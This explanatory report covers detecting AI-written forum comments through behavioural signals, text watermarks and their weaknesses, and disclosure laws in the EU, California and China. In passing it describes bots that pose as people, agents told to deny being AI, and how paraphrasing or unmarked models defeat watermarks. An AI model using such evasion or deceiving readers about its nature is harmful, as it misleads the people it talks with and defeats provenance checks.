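An account's whole history may be long enough to judge even when a single comment is too short. Suppose a detector flags 60% of an AI account's comments but 10% of a typical person's. One flag is weak evidence, but over 50 comments the detector would flag about 30 of the AI account's and about 5 of the person's. This works only if the errors are independent. If the detector flags 40% of a person's comments because of their normal style, checking more comments will only make the false accusation look stronger.

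Platforms can also use evidence other than wording, such as whether an account posts around the clock, answers faster than anyone could type, or repeats the same sequence of actions. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents each Twitter account's history as a string of letters (O for an original post, R for a repost, P for a reply), then compresses the string like a computer file. A repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one. The software combines this measure with profile data and detector scores from all the account's posts. It classified 98.5% of accounts correctly in one dataset and 97.5% in another.

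Those results probably overstate how well the method would work on a live platform. One dataset came from a simulation. In the other, the human accounts came from separate collections, some several years older. The software's inputs include the date each account was created, so it may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends a harder test, in which the human accounts post as often as the bots and the software has to classify accounts from a later period than the ones it learned from.

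Coordination is harder to hide than any one account's habits. Two accounts that each comment in 10 of a forum's 1,000 threads would share an average of 0.1 threads if they chose at random. If they share eight and always agree, common interests alone probably don't explain it. Moderators can find such pairs without judging the prose, and might have found miraholt31 and Lena Brandt this way if the pair had worked together more often. *TeleTwin* (2026) explains that researchers turned from single accounts to coordination because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with ones that people run.

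*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that operators of coordinated accounts have adapted to these detection methods by varying the accounts' posting intervals and imitating the language of real communities. Regular timing can also come from a person's scheduling tool, which is one of the problems with the attempt to sort Moltbook's agents by their posting times.

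Another approach compares an account's new posts with its older ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, which looks for sudden changes in an account's writing style that may mean the owner has sold or automated it. Personal style can also help identify a writer. Given only the text, Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 31% of the recent Reddit comments that Desai and colleagues tested, and behind 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. This kind of identification could help show that a regular user wrote a disputed comment, but it also makes it harder to stay anonymous.

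None of these signals can reliably distinguish a person who pastes AI text from one who writes their own. Someone who copies a chatbot's answers into Reddit still sleeps at night, posts at irregular times and has an ordinary history of votes and reposts. A change in style might suggest they have started using AI, but it could equally mean they have hired an editor. A new account has no earlier style to compare against.

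Speed is only slightly more informative. At 40 words a minute, a 300-word reply takes seven and a half minutes to type. If it appears 20 seconds after the comment it answers, nobody typed it in that time, but it could have come from an AI agent, a person using a chatbot, or a person pasting an answer they wrote earlier. A platform could record whether users paste text into the comment box, but many people draft long posts in another program, and anyone can retype a chatbot's answer.

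## How do text watermarks work, and what does a detected mark prove?

A text watermark is stronger evidence of AI use than writing style, because a provider builds it into its model's word choices and tests for it with a secret key. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all mark at least some of the text their models generate. A detected mark shows that a particular company's model probably processed the text, but not whose ideas the text contains.

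### Random choices that a key can reproduce

A model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Readers hardly care which word appears, so the program uses a random number to choose, and normally nobody can recover that number afterwards. A provider can instead compute the number from a secret key and the few words before it. It looks just as random to everyone else, but the provider can recompute it later and check whether the text matches.

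*Keyrings and TextOrca*, which presents the French AI company Mistral's own watermark, compares watermarking to generating coin tosses from a secret number. The tosses look fair, but anyone who knows the number can replay them. A fair coin would match a particular run of 12 tosses only once in 4,096 tries, on average.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022. The program uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the model gives "overcast" 80% and "grey" 20%, and the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey". Then "overcast" scores 0.5^1.25, or about 0.42, and "grey" scores 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the text continues with "grey". The numbers change with the preceding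 tokens, and over many contexts with these probabilities the program still picks "overcast" 80% of the time, which is why researchers call such schemes distortion-free.

To test a text, the detector recomputes r for each token and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln(1 − r) averages 1 per token. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should therefore score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high r, which raises the score. The "grey" in the example contributes 2.3. A score of 260 for a 200-token text would be strong evidence of the mark.

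One drawback is that the same prompt tends to produce the same answer each time, because the key settles every choice. TextSeal, Meta's version of the scheme, restores some variety by switching at random between two keys (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*).

### Green lists and the z-score

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that changes the probabilities themselves. At each step, the program uses the key and the preceding token to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then raises the model's raw score for every green token by a fixed amount. Raising it by 2, for example, multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "grey" rises from 20% to about 65%.

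The detector counts green tokens. If γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count, G, is above that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If a text has 200 tokens and the green list covers half the vocabulary, chance alone would produce about 100 green tokens. If the detector finds 130, then z = 30 / √50, or about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts should score that high. A 1% false positive rate requires a z of only about 2.3, or 117 green tokens in this example.

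For a given proportion of green tokens, z grows with the square root of T, the text's length in tokens. A 40-token comment with the same proportion of green tokens, 26 out of 40, has a z of only 1.9 and would escape detection. Repeated phrases would distort the count, so the detector scores each pair of neighbouring tokens only once.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how the program chooses each token. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and scores each one using the key and the preceding tokens. The candidates then meet in a knockout tournament, in which the higher score wins each match, and the overall winner becomes the next token. To detect the mark, software recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and checks whether their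 average is unusually high.

A tournament with two candidates shows why this need not distort the text. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 80% and "grey" has 20%. Both candidates are "overcast" 64% of the time and both are "grey" 4% of the time. They differ the remaining 32% of the time, and each word wins half of those matches when averaged over all possible keys. "Overcast" therefore wins 64% + 16% = 80% of the time, the same as without the watermark. More rounds give the key more influence and make the mark stronger. SynthID-Text also has a setting that makes the signal clearer but distorts the probabilities.

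### Why short and exact texts carry little signal

All three schemes work only where the model has more than one plausible way to continue the text. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" is right. Every candidate in a tournament would be "Mathematica", so the key could not affect the result.

Aaronson's score depends heavily on how often the model has a choice of tokens. If the model is choosing evenly between two tokens, the chosen token adds 1.5 to the score on average, compared with 1 in unmarked text. A passage of 200 such choices would score about 300 instead of 200, which is seven standard deviations above the unmarked average. But if only 50 of the 200 tokens are such choices and the context fixes the rest, the expected score is 225. That is less than two standard deviations above 200, so a detector with a 1%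 false positive rate would usually miss the watermark.

Code is often this predictable, and Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, single it out as particularly hard to watermark. Nemecek and colleagues compared code with prose by running the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small models with public weights, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56–59% of 400-token passages. For code, detection was close to chance. In at least a quarter of the code samples, the program was character-for-character identical with and without the watermark.

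Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, which is longer than many forum comments. Watermarks are therefore less reliable on short comments, which are also the main weakness of style detectors on forums, though for a different reason.

### Which providers mark their text

EU law has required providers to mark generated text since August 2026, which explains why two of the three big deployments are only months old. By December they looked like this:

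| Provider | Watermark | Where it is on | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, through a rollout announced in October 2026; optional for API customers anywhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

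Anthropic began watermarking text with models launched on or after 2 August 2026 and has since added many older ones. According to Anthropic, the mark also appears when people use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. On several older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software, so other developers can add it to their models.

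OpenAI was more hesitant, and explained in 2024 why it was not releasing a text watermark it had built years earlier. Willison (2024) quotes a report on OpenAI's 2023 survey of ChatGPT users. In the survey, 69% thought that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, still calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

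The company is not making the mark a global default. It is off by default for API customers, who can turn it on for some models. A Reddit comment written with ChatGPT in Ohio will normally carry no mark, but one written in Lyon should carry one once the rollout reaches that user. In November, Dao and colleagues said the rollout to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was still under way.

### What textGrain detects

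In Aaronson's scheme, the key uses up all the randomness in a choice. OpenAI's textGrain lets the key use only a set fraction, which OpenAI calls an entropy budget, with entropy measuring how much choice the model has. Xiang Li, first author on the textGrain technical report, explains the idea in an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan [樊], 2026), a China Science Daily article. Suppose a model would continue "The weather today is" with "warm" or "cold", at 50% each. Half of all keys might raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half might lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the odds are unchanged, and the model can still pick either word with any key.

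A provider that wants this variety must accept a weaker mark. *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a successor to Meta's scheme, proves that no distortion-free watermark of its kind can gain more evidence per token than the entropy it removes.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology content, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics and other content that allows less choice of words.

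These rates are much higher than those Nemecek and colleagues found for SynthID-Text, but the tests used different models, prompts and detectors. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or beat the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text. Mistral reports that its Keyrings watermark does better than textGrain, SynthID-Text and TextSeal2, detecting 91–95% of 256-token outputs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each company's comparison favours its own product, and there is no agreed test for comparing them.

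### What editing does to a mark

Replacing words with synonyms quickly weakens a mark. In the test Fan describes, the detector found the mark in 92% of unchanged 400-token texts. Replacing 10% of the words lowered that rate to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

The fall is so steep because each token's mark depends on the tokens before it. According to Dao and colleagues, textGrain and SynthID-Text both combine the key with the four preceding tokens. A detector can therefore recompute the right numbers for a token only if that token and the four before it are all intact. If a writer replaces 10% of tokens at random, the chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the writer replaces 25%, the chance is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so about three-quarters of the signal is lost.

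A scheme that looks back only one token keeps 56% of its signal after the same edit. But marks that depend on fewer tokens are easier for outsiders to work out and imitate, and their false positive rates are more uneven.

textGrain's design can also make edited text harder to recognise. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculate how much of a long text must keep its mark for any test to find it. In their basic setting, n^(−p) is the share of n tokens that keep the mark, and n^(−q) is the probability that the model picks something other than its favourite token. Detection is possible in the long run if p + q is below 1/2 for textGrain, and if 2p + q is below 1 for Aaronson's scheme. The entropy budget itself is not to blame. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct another scheme that removes just as much entropy and can still be detected where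 textGrain cannot, so they trace the difference to the particular way textGrain links words to the key.

In a text of 10,000 tokens where the model's most likely token typically has a probability of 97.5%, q is 0.4. For textGrain, p must then be below 0.1, which means about 40% of the tokens must keep their mark. For Aaronson's scheme, p can be as high as 0.3, so 6% is enough. The theory ignores constant factors, so these percentages show only the direction and rough size of the difference. For text with many plausible tokens at every step, q is close to 0 and the difference disappears.

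### One key for every text

A "1% false positive rate" usually describes an average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, but a provider draws one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of keys never flagged human text and the other 10% flagged a tenth of it, the average would be 1%. A provider that drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of human text, ten times the stated rate.

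Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several schemes on up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections. On the worst collection, about 15% of green-list keys had a false positive rate above 1.5%. Some keys put common continuations of "the" on the green list, so almost any English text contains too many green tokens. Schemes that look back four tokens largely avoid this, because few four-token sequences are common. Even so, with some textGrain keys, the detector flagged more than 2% of unmarked texts in some collections. textGrain's detector is not public, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's technical report.

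SynthID-Text's main detector has a bigger problem because it uses a learned score with no formula for how unmarked text should behave, so its developers set the cut-off using a sample of unmarked text. With a cut-off based on ordinary web pages, its false-positive rate on other web pages matched the target, but it wrongly flagged over a third of unmarked Python code on average. Dao and colleagues suspect, but cannot confirm, that Google uses this detector. GitHub maintainers should be very wary of a positive result from any detector calibrated only on prose.

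The paper's remedy is a much stricter cut-off. A provider that wants to keep false positives to 1% should set its detector to an average false-positive rate of 0.0025% over all keys. At most 0.5% of keys can then have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise those keys alone would push the average higher. The chance of drawing one of those keys, plus the chance of a false flag with any other key, is then at most 1%. The stricter cut-off barely reduces detection in 1,000-token texts, where the rebuilt textGrain detector still caught 99.9%, but it reduces detection more in short passages. For a green list, it means a z of about 4.1, which the text with 130 green tokens out of 200 would still just reach. The remedy does not work for SynthID-Text's learned detector, because nothing guarantees that detector's average false-positive rate.

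### Translation, proofreading and quotation

A mark shows which company's model probably chose some of the words. If a woman writes a post in Czech and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word. The translation therefore carries a full watermark, even though the argument, examples and experience are hers. A detector cannot distinguish her post from one that Claude invented.

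Anthropic explains that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and its corrections may leave too weak a watermark to detect. Heavier polishing leaves a stronger mark because the model chooses more of the words. But if a model supplied only a false statistic in a human-written post, it would leave almost no trace.

Quoting AI text can make a person's own comment test positive. Suppose someone pastes 200 tokens of a chatbot's answer into a forum to criticise it, then adds 200 tokens of their own. With the green list from the earlier example, the quoted half has 130 green tokens and the person's half has about 100. The total is 230 out of 400, so z = 30 / √100 = 3. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag the whole comment, including the half the person wrote. Moderators should at least remove quotations before testing a comment.

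According to Fan, OpenAI's documents state that its watermark cannot show how much of a text a person wrote, who holds the copyright or legal responsibility, which account generated it, or whether its facts are right. Providers also deny that the mark identifies anyone. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no information about the user. But a company could give each customer a separate key and see which one matched, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company could tell it was doing this. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, which is plausible but rests on the company's word.

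People can also forge marks, at least in principle, so that text no model wrote appears to come from a particular provider. A positive result is a reason to ask the poster how they wrote the text. As with style detectors, a larger share of positive results will be wrong on forums where marked text is rarer.

### Why unmarked text may still be AI text

An agent running on one of Anthropic's models wrote Lena Brandt's GitHub comments in July 2026, before Anthropic introduced its watermark, so a detector would have found nothing in them. A detector can't distinguish text a person typed from AI text that was generated before the rollouts, came from an API customer who left the mark off, is short, or has been paraphrased.

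Each provider also has its own key, so a detector for Claude's mark will not find ChatGPT's. To check a comment of unknown origin, a moderator would need access to every provider's detector. Using them all would also increase false positives. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, with independent errors, would together wrongly flag almost 10%.

Watermarks are easier to avoid with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The program that draws the tokens usually adds the watermark, so someone who runs a model on their own computer can use a program that leaves it out. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, explains that the usual approaches depend on the provider keeping the model's parameters secret, and proposes a scheme designed for open models. Another scheme, GaussMark, adds a secret pattern of small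 random changes to the model's weights, so the mark is present whatever program a user runs. Such schemes can help only if the developer uses them before releasing a model, and they do nothing about models people have already downloaded.

The people with the strongest reasons to hide AI text are the most likely to use a model without a watermark. Willison argued in 2024 that because a determined cheat could switch to such a model, watermarks were ineffective and put the companies that adopted them at a disadvantage. The second objection is weaker now that several large providers have adopted watermarks, but the first still holds for anyone running a network of fake accounts. Xiang Li makes a more modest case for textGrain, saying it mainly catches people who paste AI text unchanged. On a forum, they may be a large share of the people who pass off AI text as their own.

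### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

In response to Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, some users cancelled their subscriptions, and many complained that the watermark would worsen Claude's prose and especially its code. A GitHub tool advertised as removing the mark received more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Goedecke explains that if Claude prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20%, readers will get "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark. Part of the objection came from some critics who wrongly took the "overcast" and "grey" example to mean that the watermark would make Claude use the second-best word. That description fits a green list much better, since a green list does change the odds.

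Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked text in a test of nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs up or down. The test was very large, but Google ran it itself and published only overall results. It also used a SynthID-Text setting designed not to distort individual responses.

Nemecek and colleagues ran a smaller independent test. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it. The two unmarked answers used different random numbers, so comparing them showed how much ordinary responses vary. The watermark changed the text's perplexity by an average of 0.3%, which was no more than ordinary variation. An AI judge that compared marked and unmarked answers called most pairs a tie and otherwise showed almost no preference.

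The results for code were less even. Of Gemma's programs, 61.8% passed their tests with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% without the watermark to 60.7% with it, more than chance would explain. So the critics were right that a watermark can affect code, but the effect was small and appeared in only one of the two models. Anthropic says it applies no watermark where code needs an exact term, which should reduce any harm. However, outsiders cannot compare Claude's output with and without the mark.

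With one fixed key, a watermark also makes answers to the same prompt more alike, because the same few words always push the next choice in the same direction. "Undistorted" doesn't rule this out, since it is another average over all possible keys. Nobody would notice the similarity in a single answer, so it hardly affects someone who wants one email, but it could matter to a novelist who asks for 20 different openings. TextSeal's second key, textGrain's entropy budget and Mistral's sets of keys are all meant to limit this.

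### Who may run the detectors?

A mark is of little use to readers who cannot test for it. *Text Watermarking* (2026), a post on a personal blog, predicts that providers will generally offer a way to check texts, "Or not, if they decide you’re not entitled". That prediction has been about right so far. Anthropic lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups among those eligible for the private preview of its detection tool. Some companies that must check marks on their own Claude output can also use it. The list does not include volunteer forum moderators or people whose posts are in dispute.

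OpenAI decides on applications for access to its detector case by case, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives. Xiang Li argues that open access would also let people keep rewording a text and checking it until the mark was gone. This is a serious argument against unlimited public access, but it does not justify excluding moderators, since a provider could limit how many checks each approved user makes.

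Nemecek and colleagues object that the provider sets the detector's cut-off, decides who may use it and rules on disputes, so someone whose text is wrongly flagged can contest the result only through the provider. They call for independent audits, published error rates, and detectors that return a score as well as a verdict. They also mention watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the provider can create. These would let an accused poster run the test independently, but would also let people trying to remove the mark test their edits as often as they like.

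Wider access to watermark tests would be of limited help to accused people. Although a positive result can support an accusation, so much AI text carries no detectable mark that a negative result cannot clear anyone. For someone in Jamir Nazir's position, drafts would still be better evidence than any watermark test.

### Content credentials

For images and other files, providers also use content credentials, which are notes that record where a file came from. The tool that creates or edits the file attaches the note and signs it cryptographically with a private key that only the issuer has. Software can check the signature without that key, so anyone can confirm who issued the note and whether somebody has altered it since. The format is an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use.

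Checking credentials requires no secret, so public access is much less of a problem. Anthropic offers a free tool that reads the credentials on Claude's files. OpenAI has a public tool for images and audio that checks for both credentials and watermarks. Credentials can also carry more detail than a watermark, including a file's editing history.

But the note is stored alongside the content and is easy to lose. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all remove it. OpenAI therefore also puts an invisible SynthID watermark in the image itself, which is more likely to survive a screenshot. If OpenAI's tool finds neither the note nor the watermark, the company draws no conclusion about whether the image came from OpenAI.

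Credentials are almost useless for forum comments. When someone copies a paragraph from a document, they copy the characters and perhaps the formatting, but the signed note stays in the original file. A comment box also has nowhere to put such a note. A text watermark survives copying because it consists of the words themselves, so rewording can destroy it.

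## What do disclosure laws require, and whom do they miss?

A private person who posts AI text as their own normally breaks no disclosure law in the EU or California, but in China they must declare that it is AI-generated. Most disclosure laws apply only to companies that build AI systems or use them professionally, and several don't cover text.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

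| Duty under Article 50 | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output in a form that software can read | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

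The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets each duty. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they learn it is an AI no later than the first exchange. The Commission's examples include customer-service chatbots, coding agents and AI bots on social networks. A line in the terms and conditions or an invisible watermark is not enough. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

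Providers can leave out the notice if the AI's involvement is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use qualifies, because they don't expect a human reviewer. An agent that comments in a public GitHub thread would not qualify, since developers there expect to meet other people.

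The duty covers only direct interaction with an AI. When someone copies a chatbot's answer into a forum, the reader is not interacting directly with the AI, so the provider does not have to notify the reader. A company cannot avoid the duty just by giving an employee the power to step in; a person must actually review and send the AI's replies.

The AI Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law pointed out when the guidelines were still a draft. But the Commission's help desk interprets the Act's definition of an AI system as covering agents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Providers often cannot know in advance whether an agent will interact with a person. Under the guidelines, they should therefore build agents that disclose that they are AI wherever they are reasonably likely to interact with someone.

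They also expect an agent to disclose whom it is acting for. This is harder to justify, because Article 50 requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. Someone who posts anonymously through an agent would also lose the anonymity they would have kept by posting directly.

A bigger weakness is that this duty falls on the provider, while the operator usually decides how an agent presents itself. A company might take another firm's agent, give it an invented customer's name and tell it to deny being an AI. The company becomes a provider if it modifies the system and puts it into service under its own name or trademark. But a covert bot doesn't carry the company's name or trademark, so the company could argue that it is only a deployer. A court might well reject that argument because accepting it would reward concealment, but no court has ruled on it yet.

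The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI's speech from a person's. A system built only to post on r/changemyview for a study would arguably qualify too, so Article 50 might not prevent a repeat of the University of Zurich's experiment. Research ethics rules would still apply, and the forum's moderators accused the Zurich researchers of breaking them.

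### Marking the output

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. It did not delay the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied. The exemption covers correcting grammar and light polishing that leaves the substance and style alone, but not summarising a text or rewriting it so that its style, structure and meaning change.

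The Commission also lists translation as exempt, but a post that Claude translates can still carry Anthropic's full watermark. A watermark therefore does not show that the law required one, or that the poster had anything to disclose.

Source code needs no mark, even if it includes comments in ordinary language. Very short output, such as a single word or an image caption, is also exempt. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, explained that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts. The drafters discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many forum comments probably fall below that length and go unmarked.

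Article 50 requires AI output to carry a mark that people can detect. According to the European Commission, providers must give anyone who may see the content a way to detect the mark. Anthropic offers detection only in a private preview and OpenAI approves users case by case, which shuts out most readers and forum moderators, so on a plain reading neither company meets this requirement. The companies could reply that open detectors help people strip the marks, making them less robust, and that Article 50 also requires robustness. The guidelines let providers use their own detection tools until a common standard exists, but do not explicitly allow them to restrict who uses those tools.

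### Deepfakes, public-interest text and editors

Under the Act, deployers must label deepfakes, which can be images, audio or video but not text. A deepfake must resemble an existing person, object, place or event, but the Commission also counts resemblance to anyone who could plausibly exist. A company that gives its forum bot a realistic AI-generated face as a profile picture must therefore label the picture, even though the face belongs to nobody.

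The labelling duty applies to text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A post on an open forum counts as published because an indefinite and fairly large number of strangers can read it. "Informing" includes giving opinions, and matters of public interest include politics, public health, and any economic or cultural development that people may debate. A company would have to label its AI-written posts about a new tax, but not its AI-written product descriptions, unless they made claims about something like health, safety or sustainability.

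The duty to disclose does not apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. Reviewers must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, and the Zurich researchers' check for harmful comments would not have been either. If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor approves the text, the deployer loses the exemption.

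Whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish their identity or role, along with contact details. This makes the exemption reasonable, because readers who see no label still have someone to complain to. It suits newspapers better than forums, where a company posting under a false name can hardly identify its editor without revealing itself.

### The exemption for private people

The AI Act's obligations for deployers do not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's Q&A *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this exemption covers people who make deepfakes and post them on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, so a paid influencer must label deepfakes.

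The Commission had considered a narrower exemption. According to heise's *AI Transparency*, the draft guidelines would have required labels on privately made content shared on social platforms if it "can influence political opinion". The final version has no such condition, so a private person can post AI-written political arguments under their own name without breaking Article 50, though the provider of the AI must still mark its output.

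Platforms that only host other people's AI content are not deployers either. The guidelines encourage them to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of such content.

### The code of practice and the fines

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is meant to help companies show that they comply. One part covers marking by providers and the other covers labelling by deployers, and companies can sign either or both. The code does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, which is the duty most relevant to bots on forums.

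About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, the European Commission's list (2026) had 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the part for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but organisations that do not sign must show compliance some other way and can expect more questions from regulators.

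Signing the EU's code of practice does not prove compliance. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single technique yet meets all four of Article 50's requirements for marks and that there are no common tests. Providers will at first rely largely on their own tests. On the day the December deadline passed, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that the EU was still working on its technical standards for marking.

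Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. The 7% maximum given in some reports applies to practices the Act bans outright. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that one such ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on the same day as the December marking deadline.

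### California's two laws

California passed a law specifically about bots in 2018, effective July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated online account where all or almost all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person. Using one is illegal only if the user intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The user must also intend to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message, in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

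These conditions exclude most of the accounts in this field. A bot that invents a trauma to win an argument about parenting is not trying to sell anything or win votes. Even a bot that praises a product under a false name might fall outside the law if everything it wrote about the product was true. If a person approves each AI-written post before it appears, the operator can argue that the account is not a bot at all. The law also places no duty on platforms.

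California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool, put hidden disclosures in the content their systems generate, and let users add visible ones. These requirements cover only images, video and audio, so a company that generates only text is exempt. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a company is in violation counts separately.

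An amendment in 2025 moved the start of these duties from January to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 also began to apply. From 1 January 2027, the amendment will also require social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users to look for standard provenance data in content, show users what they find and avoid knowingly removing it. This should help people check photographs, but it will do little to help them check plain-text comments.

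### Fake reviews and the federal government

The main US federal rule on passing off comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Since October 2024, it has banned businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product. It also bans them from exaggerating their influence for commercial purposes by buying followers or views that they know, or should know, are fake. Each violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000.

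The rule applies to reviews written by AI or by people, and prohibits those that describe a false experience. A guest who spent three nights in a hotel can therefore have ChatGPT write the review, but the hotel can't post one from an imaginary guest, even if a person wrote it. Readers in the experiments on AI reviews seemed to care about the same distinction.

The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on them until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so California's laws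 continue to apply unless Congress, an authorized federal agency, or a court displaces them.

### China's duties on users

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further than the EU's or California's because they apply at every stage from generation to posting. AI services must add visible labels to text, images, audio and video that could mislead the public, and hidden labels to file metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, with no general exemption for private users.

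Platforms must then check what people upload. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If the metadata does not but the user has declared AI use, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI content.

The three levels show uncertainty better than a simple yes or no, but the lowest one lets a platform publicly label a person's own writing as suspected AI. A forum comment has no metadata to check, so if the writer declares nothing, the platform must rely on a visible label or on other signs, which may include writing style.

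The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, hiding or forging a label. The ban on forgery is unusual because it can apply to a person who presents human work as AI output.

### South Korea, India and other US states

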